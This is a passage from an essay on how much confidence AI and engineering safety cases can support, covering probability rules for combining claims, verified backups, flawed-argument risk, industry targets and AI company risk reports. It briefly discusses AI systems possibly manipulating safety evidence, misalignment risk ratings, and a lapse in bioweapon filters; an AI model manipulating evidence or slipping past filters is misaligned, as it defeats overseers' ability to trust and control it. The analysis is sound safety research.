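Claims can also be cumulative, with each one relying on those before it. For example, the company can revise its safety case after an attack only if it has detected the attack. The assessor then multiplies the confidence in detection by the confidence in revision given detection, and so on. Barrett and colleagues' three claims have this form, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product rule is exactly right for them. With confidences of 48, 81 and 56 percent, the result is 21.8 percent, so the new method gives no higher confidence in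 that example.

The table shows how much this choice matters. It starts from three claims at 90, 85 and 80 percent. In the cumulative case, the second and third figures become 89 and 95 percent, because each is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | at least 55 percent |
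| All are needed and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61 percent |
| Each relies on the ones before | Product of the conditional confidences | 76 percent |
| They cover separate, equally important circumstances | Average | 85 percent |
| They check the same thing, and the weaker checks add nothing | Highest confidence | 90 percent |
| They check the same thing and fail independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7 percent |

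An assessor who wrongly treats three overlapping checks as independent would put her doubt at 0.3 percent when it should be 10 percent. Evidence about whether the checks fail together therefore matters more than a small improvement in any one of them.

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply each result by the confidence in a side-claim, for example that two checks are diverse. If the assessor is only 90 percent sure of this, her 99.5 percent falls to just under 90 percent, which is lower than the 95 percent she had from testing alone. That can't be right, because the tests are no worse if the checks overlap. When diversity is in doubt, it is safer to claim only the confidence of the stronger check.

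The weighted average gives the right answer if only one of the circumstances will arise, as when the question is whether the system will cope with the next hazard it meets. But the claim that the system handles every hazard is true only if all three smaller claims are true, so its probability cannot exceed that of the least likely one, which is 80 percent.

For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which facts influence which others, with a probability for each combination. Their example is a program that has passed tests judged by an "oracle", a procedure that decides whether each output is right. The program and the oracle come from the same specification, so a mistake in it can make both wrong. With probabilities that they admit they "plucked from the air", a correct program passes 98.5 percent of the time and an incorrect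 one 33 percent.

A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the program is correct by about three, whereas passing one round of the Miller–Rabin test multiplies the odds that a number is prime by at least four. The network's assumptions imply 98.5 percent confidence in the program before any testing and 99.5 percent after a pass. A reviewer who sees only the final figure could easily credit the tests with confidence that came almost entirely from the starting assumptions.

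### Soundness and defeaters before numbers

In Assurance 2.0, confidence is calculated only after the argument has passed two other checks. The first is logical. Each claim must follow deductively from the claims beneath it, and reviewers must accept that the evidence supports the lowest ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reject steps in which the smaller claims only "strongly suggest" the larger one, because such a step is either a fallacy or missing a claim, and the missing claim may conceal a danger. For example, an argument that goes through the hazards one by one needs a side-claim that the list is complete.

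In the second examination, reviewers look for defeaters. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it in the argument. The developers can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. They also have to consider how residual doubts add up, since ten unresolved minor warnings from a static analysis tool might be acceptable when 100 would not be.

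The goal is what epistemologists call indefeasible justification. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term to mean that developers have considered every credible objection so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. This doesn't require certainty, since a designer may know that a sensor could fail but have shown that the system tolerates the failure. Developers can also use this standard to decide when they can stop, which they can't do with a percentage alone.

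This standard would be very hard to meet for a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby, who mainly had conventional systems such as aircraft controls in mind, say that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Barrett and colleagues met a related problem in their cyberattack example. If reviewers leave some doubt about whether monitoring will detect a new kind of attack, they have to show that the risk is negligible, but the company relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee those attacks.

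### Objections to numerical confidence

In a 2016 report for NASA, Patrick Graydon and C. Michael Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence. They changed some of the inputs in each method's own examples and showed that every method could give an implausible answer.

Averaging confidence across claims can hide a weak one. If a claim depends on 20 smaller ones, 19 at 95 percent confidence and one at 5 percent, the average is still 90.5 percent. The average also depends on how the claims are divided. Two claims at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent without any new evidence. In a third counterexample, Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 85 percent to 0.01 percent, and the calculated confidence in the system's safety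 fell only from 89.5 to 86.4 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods failed because they used a single number for both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, a claim at 5 percent or a hazard list at 0.01 percent would fail the logical examination, so neither would be averaged with the other claims. Even if an assessor kept the hazard list, Bloomfield and Rushby's method would multiply its confidence by that of the side-claim, giving 0.009 percent. They dismiss the example of the split claim as contrived, since dividing the evidence into ten parts would reduce confidence in each part.

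This answers the extreme cases better than the moderate ones. A claim at 70 percent might well pass a reviewer's judgment. With 19 others at 95 percent, the average would be about 94 percent, but the probability that all 20 are true could not exceed 70 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to draw attention to such weak claims, and it can if reviewers look at the separate numbers as well as the total. Proper weights would also solve the problem of the split claim, because the ten parts would share the original's weight, but somebody would still have to justify the weights.

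Graydon and Holloway also worry that numbers give a false sense of precision. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this example but reply that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using numbers mainly to compare arguments and to decide where more evidence would be worth gathering.

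### A tested system with a verified backup

Engineers can sometimes combine a test and a proof in a way that avoids most of these difficulties. Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The main system ran about 100,000 lines of code when assessors examined it in the early 1990s. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults, so the requirement allowed the system to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup used no software and was so simple that a claim that it had no design faults might have been believable.

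Multiplying the failure rates of two such systems is usually wrong, because both tend to fail on the same difficult demands. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, instead multiplied two different kinds of probability. Let p_A be the probability that the tested system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the backup is not perfect. "Perfect" means that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Then:

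P(the whole system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument has three steps:

1. The whole system can fail only if the tested part fails on that demand and the backup is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails every time the tested part does.
3. Perfection belongs to the backup's whole design and is the same for every demand. A failure of the tested part on one demand therefore gives no information about it, so the probabilities multiply.

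With p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at one in 100, the whole system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The risk is unusual in that, over a million demands, the expected number of failures is at most ten, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of up to about a thousand.

The third step holds only if the assessor knows p_A and p_B. In practice she has to estimate them, and her estimates may be connected. If the tested system fails because its engineers misunderstood what the plant needs, she should wonder whether the backup's designers made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that some common cause defeats both:

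P(the whole system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With the same p_A and p_B as before, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better testing and verification reduced both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 had a failure with such a common cause. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one in charge had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching them. A separate device could have warned the crew, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. A mistaken rule about when a control computer counts as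 healthy had disabled this backup.

Another method, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, needs no assumption about how the two estimates are related. If an assessor is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that p_B is too, she can be 85 percent confident, by the sum-of-doubts rule, that the whole system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. That leaves a 15 percent chance that the failure rate is higher, with no limit on how much higher.

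A formal proof is good evidence of perfection but does not guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly verified software, but acknowledge that nobody yet has experience of assessing such probabilities. Even one failure of the backup in testing disproves the claim that it is perfect, and they say that engineers must then replace the whole backup.

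An AI company could use the same design. Suppose an AI agent manages payments, and a small verified program blocks any transfer above a fixed limit. Tests would provide the agent's failure rate, and the proof would provide the program's probability of perfection. Barring common causes of failure, an attacker who could make the agent fail at will would get an excessive payment through only if the program were imperfect, so the chance of success is at most p_B, however many times the attacker tries. A second language model could not replace the program in this calculation, because nobody could plausibly claim that the model is perfect. The bound also covers only harms that someone can specify exactly, so it applies to payments over the limit but not to a series of small fraudulent ones.

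### Doubt about the argument itself

Common causes are one reason why a very small calculated probability may be misleading. A more general reason is that the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is:

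P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵, to the total risk. Adding the report's 10⁻⁹ barely changes this, so the true risk is about 10,000 times the reported figure. Lowering 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵ through a better calculation would still leave the total at about 10⁻⁵.

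The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In studies of hospitals, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involved a wrong dose, even though the arithmetic was simple and patients' lives depended on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

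Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculation is correct. Multiplying the three gives P(A). In a safety case for an AI model, the theory might be that test results predict behavior in use, and the model might be a particular distribution of prompts. Rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal a mistake in the theory or the model.

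A flawed argument may overestimate a moderate risk as easily as underestimate it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Although every argument might be flawed, Ord and colleagues argue that people can still become confident that a risk is very small, because a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the same 1 percent risk if both fail, the total falls to about 10⁻⁸. Two analyses by the same team, from the same specification, would not achieve this.

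The same reasoning limits what forty rounds of Miller–Rabin can show. The bound of 2⁻⁸⁰ assumes a correct program and unpredictable bases, and Albrecht and colleagues found libraries that used predictable ones. Suppose the chance that such a mistake has let a composite number through is one in a million. That is about a billion billion times 2⁻⁸⁰, so running eighty rounds instead of forty would not make the result noticeably more reliable, but checking the number with a different program written by different people might.

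For a formal proof, P(X | A) is zero, because failure is impossible if the proof and all its assumptions are right. The probability of failure is then just the second term. If a verified program has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, as in Littlewood and Rushby's example, and an imperfect one has one chance in 1,000 of causing an accident in a given year, the yearly risk is 10⁻⁵. A randomized check with an error bound of 2⁻⁸⁰ and equally doubtful assumptions would give the same figure to more than fifteen decimal places. Replacing such a check with a proof makes the system safer only if the proof also reduces doubt about the specification, the code or the machine.

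## How much confidence a safety case should require

Aviation, nuclear power and the process industries have each set numerical limits on how likely a disaster can be for the risk to be acceptable.

### Targets that engineers cannot measure

Civil aviation rules require each catastrophic failure condition to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. European guidance on the rule traces this figure to past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these caused by failures of aircraft systems. New designs should do no worse, so all the systems on an aircraft together may cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them. The rule also forbids designs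 in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Engineers analyze a system's hazards to find out which level it needs.

| Level | A system that people rarely need fails, when they need it | A system in constant use fails dangerously, per hour |
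|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 time in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, judges risk against pairs of figures, one upper and one lower. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, the upper figure is one in 100,000 per year for a whole site, and the lower is one in 10 million. A new plant's risk should at least be below the upper figure. Once it is below the lower one, inspectors need not press for further improvements, although the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

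Engineers can calculate how often worn or broken hardware will disable a system, but they cannot test software enough to show that it fails at most once in a billion hours. The standards therefore prescribe how to build the software. DO-178C, the aviation standard, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, one of which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods for specifying software at SIL 4. Barrett and colleagues call this an indirect assessment, because the developer supports a probability by showing that it followed a standard. DO-178C doesn't link compliance to a probability, and it cautions engineers against treating its software levels as failure rates.

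According to Levy and Perl, nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under this standard. That record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements let it push the nose down repeatedly based on data from one faulty sensor.

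A number such as 10⁻⁹ is partly a measurement and partly a statement of how much care the engineers must take. People trust the prescribed care because of decades of flights and accident investigations. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. They also have no long record of which training methods produce safe models.

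### What AI rules and company frameworks ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. The main company documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. None of them sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

| Document | What it requires before a release | Form of the standard | Who judges |
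|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | The company finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin, using risk tiers that it defines | Qualitative; companies may estimate risks in numbers or words | The company, usually with independent evaluators; the EU's AI Office receives the report |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | An explanation of why the benefits justify the risks; for the industry as a whole, it recommends "a strong argument" for safety | Qualitative | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; outside reviewers in some cases |
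| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3, September 2025 | An adequate safety case for a model that reaches a critical capability level | Qualitative | A governance body inside the company |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2, April 2025 | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Qualitative | An internal advisory group recommends, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them |

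Anthropic's policy is more precise about when its strictest recommendations begin than about what would satisfy them. For example, they apply once AI has doubled the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and a footnote explains what doubling means. The policy then recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. This argument must meet very high evidentiary standards, because by then AI systems may have produced much of the evidence and could have manipulated it.

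These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) recounts that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development on its own if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful ones in front. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

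In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of changes to the policy that these reports "quantify risk", but the headline ratings are words. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low in its February *Risk Report* (2026). In April its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. In June Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5, whose summary had "low" where a later section had "very low". By August the rating for misalignment had risen to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Readers cannot tell from the words alone how much the risk had grown. It had grown tenfold if "very low" means one in 10,000 and "low" means one in 1,000,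 but if they mean 1 percent and 2 percent, it had doubled from a level that no nuclear regulator would tolerate.

METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence Anthropic did not have when it decided to release the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's argument about AI automating research did not adequately support its rating of that risk as very low. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

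Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits information readers need to judge its conclusion. A trust that oversees the company can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report after the chief executive has approved it and have 30 days to comment, so the decision they are criticizing may already have been made.

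### Arguing for safety or collecting evidence of risk

Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases begin too late. The developer trains a model, tests it, fails to find a dangerous capability and then argues that the model is safe to release. In other industries, the safety case starts at the design stage. For an AI model, it could cover decisions to remove information about weapons from the training data or not to build an architecture whose reasoning nobody could monitor. It would then cover the safeguards at release and the monitoring afterward, until the developer withdraws the model. A named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

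They also criticize two suggestions that Clymer and colleagues made in 2024. One was to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, which Feakins and colleagues think would defeat the purpose of a method that lets each operator argue from its own circumstances. The other was for reviewers to read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

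This criticism is strong where the only evidence is tests that found no failures, since such tests cannot rule out rare ones. Evidence about how an AI system was developed should make a reviewer more confident, but it is hard to say by how much. Aircraft engineers know from past accidents which design decisions matter, while nobody has yet shown how much any particular training decision reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

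Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that safety cases should be the main thing companies publish. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, he argues that researchers asked to write a safety case have to argue that the model is safe. He says the company would probably go ahead even if they couldn't show this, and would press them to make the case look good. He prefers a risk report that collects all the important evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and the views of employees. Independent experts would review the report and the company's redactions.

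Greenblatt considers the objection that this gives up the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce and the company controls most of it, the lack of evidence sounds like a reason to stop if the company must show that its model is safe, but a reason to continue if others must provide compelling evidence of danger. He agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but he expects a focus on safety cases to produce bad ones and doubts that pointing out their flaws would lead to strong action. He suggests including a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers can attack it.

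Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case already collects evidence of risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing what safety engineers call "paper safety". This defends the method but does not remove the incentive. A nuclear operator must take its regulator's doubts seriously because the regulator can refuse permission. Few AI companies face anyone with that power, though doubts about safety sometimes affect their decisions anyway. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

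### Per use and over a whole deployment

A model with a billion uses a day and a failure rate of one in a million fails 1,000 times a day. If each failure wastes ten minutes of someone's time, the total is about 170 hours a day, which is a small loss for a service on that scale. The developer can set an acceptable failure rate per use, measure it, and fix the worst faults as they appear.

An irreversible catastrophe calls for a different calculation, because even one is too many. Suppose society will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a failure during a year of use. If the model is used a billion times a day, or about 365 billion times a year, and failures are independent, the chance of a catastrophic failure on any one use must be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. To support this with 95 percent confidence by random testing, a developer would need to run about 10¹⁵ tests without a catastrophic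 failure, which is about as many uses as the model would get in 3,000 years.

If q is the acceptable chance of at least one failure, a developer needs about 3/q times as many tests as there will be uses, whatever the size of the deployment. Running the whole deployment once in advance, without any failure, would support only a q near 1. So sampling ordinary uses cannot justify a strict limit on the total risk, even for a product with few users, unless tests are much cheaper than uses.

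Developers therefore argue from facts that hold for every use. If a model lacks the knowledge to help anyone build a weapon, it lacks that knowledge on every request. Someone who is 99.9 percent confident in that claim can put the risk for the whole deployment below one in 1,000, however many people use the model. Littlewood and Rushby's "perfection" works the same way. In both cases, the figure is a degree of belief about one fact, and more ordinary tests may do little to improve it.

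Such doubts accumulate across releases. A company that releases ten models a year, each with a separate doubt of one in 1,000, could face a risk of up to 1 percent a year, and ten such companies could raise the combined risk to 10 percent. The aviation rule starts with a limit on total risk for the whole aircraft and divides it, but nobody has set such a limit for the AI industry.

### Thresholds, proofs and checkable reasons

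A safety case could accept any kind of evidence that raises confidence above a threshold tied to the potential harm. Suppose a release brings a benefit B if the system is safe and a loss H if it is not. On average, the release does more good than harm only if confidence that the system is safe exceeds H/(B + H). The threshold is 90 percent if the loss would be nine times the benefit, and about 99.9999 percent if it would be a million times the benefit.

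A good argument for this rule is that people at risk need to know how likely they are to be harmed, and a system proved safe against a doubtful specification can be more dangerous to them than a well-tested one. A public threshold also separates the judgment of how much risk is acceptable from the measurement of that risk, as in Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate. Lee and colleagues' patterns for AI safety cases also include accepting risks by threshold.

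Someone has to supply the confidence that the rule requires, and this is difficult. Barrett and colleagues found that even a small part of a safety case needs near-certainty in every input. The argument itself may also be mistaken. A company that needs 99.9999 percent confidence to release its product has a strong incentive to arrive at that number. Applied honestly, the rule would reject nearly every case that a model is safe from very large harms, though its defenders can answer that this is the correct result.

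Others would demand proof for catastrophic and adversarial risks. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable advanced AI. A proof covers every input in its scope, including those an attacker chooses. Aviation already has a similar requirement that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability. AI has also made proofs about software cheap enough that cost is no longer a good excuse for omitting them.

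Nobody can yet write a specification for "does not help to cause a catastrophe", so a strict demand for proof would prohibit large language models in any setting where they might cause one. Some advocates of proof would accept that. The argument about attackers supports requiring worst-case guarantees, which passing ordinary tests does not provide, but deductive proof is not the only way to get them. Freivalds' check, for example, is probabilistic, yet it withstands any prover who cannot predict the verifier's random choices.

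The remaining proposal is to require reasons that others can check and that someone is accountable for, whatever the numerical confidence. This resembles Easwaran's transferability, and the public has more reason than mathematicians to want it, because whoever writes an AI safety case stands to profit from it. Anthropic, itself a developer, says in its policy that third parties should ideally determine which developers' arguments are adequate. Lee and colleagues describe a system in which government bodies or accredited companies would validate each safety case, and a registry would keep the approved versions so that auditors could trace later changes.

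An incident at Anthropic supports this view. The company runs filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reported that these filters were off for about 133 million chats by the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. No estimate of how well the filters work would have revealed this, but a reviewer who asked for evidence that all traffic passed through them might have found out.

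Still, people can check an argument thoroughly and agree that it leaves a 5 percent chance of disaster. If "whatever the number" means they should then approve it, the proposal is indefensible. It works better as a condition safety cases must meet in addition to a limit on the risk.

### Whether the decision requires knowledge

Hamami's lottery argument implies that no run of a randomized test gives knowledge. Ordinary judgments about lotteries are consistent with this. Friedman and Turri, in *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, gave 138 people short stories about a woman with a true belief. When she believed that a lottery ticket was a loser, only 11 percent of the 47 people who read that story said she knew it. When she saw a striped animal at a zoo and believed it was a zebra, 78 percent of readers said she knew, even though it might have been a painted mule. Yet at least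 38 of the 47 people who read the lottery story called her belief justified.

Friedman and Turri think people distrust conclusions about an individual case when they are drawn from facts about a whole group. In further experiments, people were more willing to say that someone knew something when the probabilistic evidence was specific to the case. Courts show a similar reluctance. If most of the audience at a rodeo sneaked in without paying, the organizers cannot win a lawsuit against a randomly chosen spectator on that basis alone.

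A court has a special reason for caution because it could blame an innocent person. Deploying a system exposes people to a risk without blaming anyone. Airlines also expose people to risk, and they fly without knowing that no accident will happen. In deciding whether to deploy, the size of the risk and people's reasons for accepting it matter more than that knowledge.

The philosophers John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley hold that people should act only on what they know. Their principle can allow the flight, since the airline may know that the risk is small. But suppose a tester sees no failures in 30,000 trials and concludes that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Her only reason to think she wasn't lucky is that such luck is improbable, so the lottery argument seems to imply that she doesn't know the failure rate either. If deployment required knowledge in this strict sense, no statistical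 test could support it. Justified high confidence is a more reasonable requirement, and a company that has it should say how confident it is rather than claim to know that the model is safe.

### A mail sorter and a pathogen

Suppose a shop wants an AI system to send 5,000 customer emails a day to the right departments. A mistake delays a reply by a few hours, and the shop will tolerate an error rate of 1 percent. It tests the system on 1,000 recent emails drawn at random, and the system misdirects four. The shop can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 0.9 percent, so the system passes. Proof would be impossible because nobody can define the right department for every email, but advocates of proof demand it only for catastrophic and adversarial risks. The shop can make its reasons checkable by keeping the test emails and putting one manager in charge of complaints,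 since outside reviewers would probably cost more than the mistakes.

Suppose a public chatbot knows enough to help someone make a pathogen capable of killing millions. If 100 people a year seriously try to get this help, and each one who succeeds has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an outbreak, then without safeguards we should expect one outbreak a year. To meet even ONR's upper figure for accidents that kill 100 people, the safeguards would have to stop all but one in 100,000 of these attempts. To show this, testers would need about 300,000 independent attempts by skilled attackers, all of which fail. Real attempts would not be independent, because an attacker who found a way through could publish it.

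No test can therefore show that this chatbot meets the threshold. The developer would have to change the system, perhaps by removing the dangerous knowledge during training or restricting access to a few vetted laboratories, and then make a claim it can support.

Proof could play a narrower role. There is no exact definition of an answer that would help to make a pathogen, but engineers can define exactly what it means for every request to pass through the filter before reaching the model. They could try to prove that the software enforces this, which would address the kind of gap that Anthropic left open for eleven months. Such a proof would not make the filter better at recognizing dangerous requests.

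Reviewers would need to see the attacks that worked, which the developer cannot safely publish, so the public would have to trust the reviewers. The reviewers could still refuse to approve a rating of "low" without numbers, ask how the developer arrived at the figures of 100 people and 1 in 100, and require a named officer to sign for both. If the officer could only guess at those figures, the release should wait.
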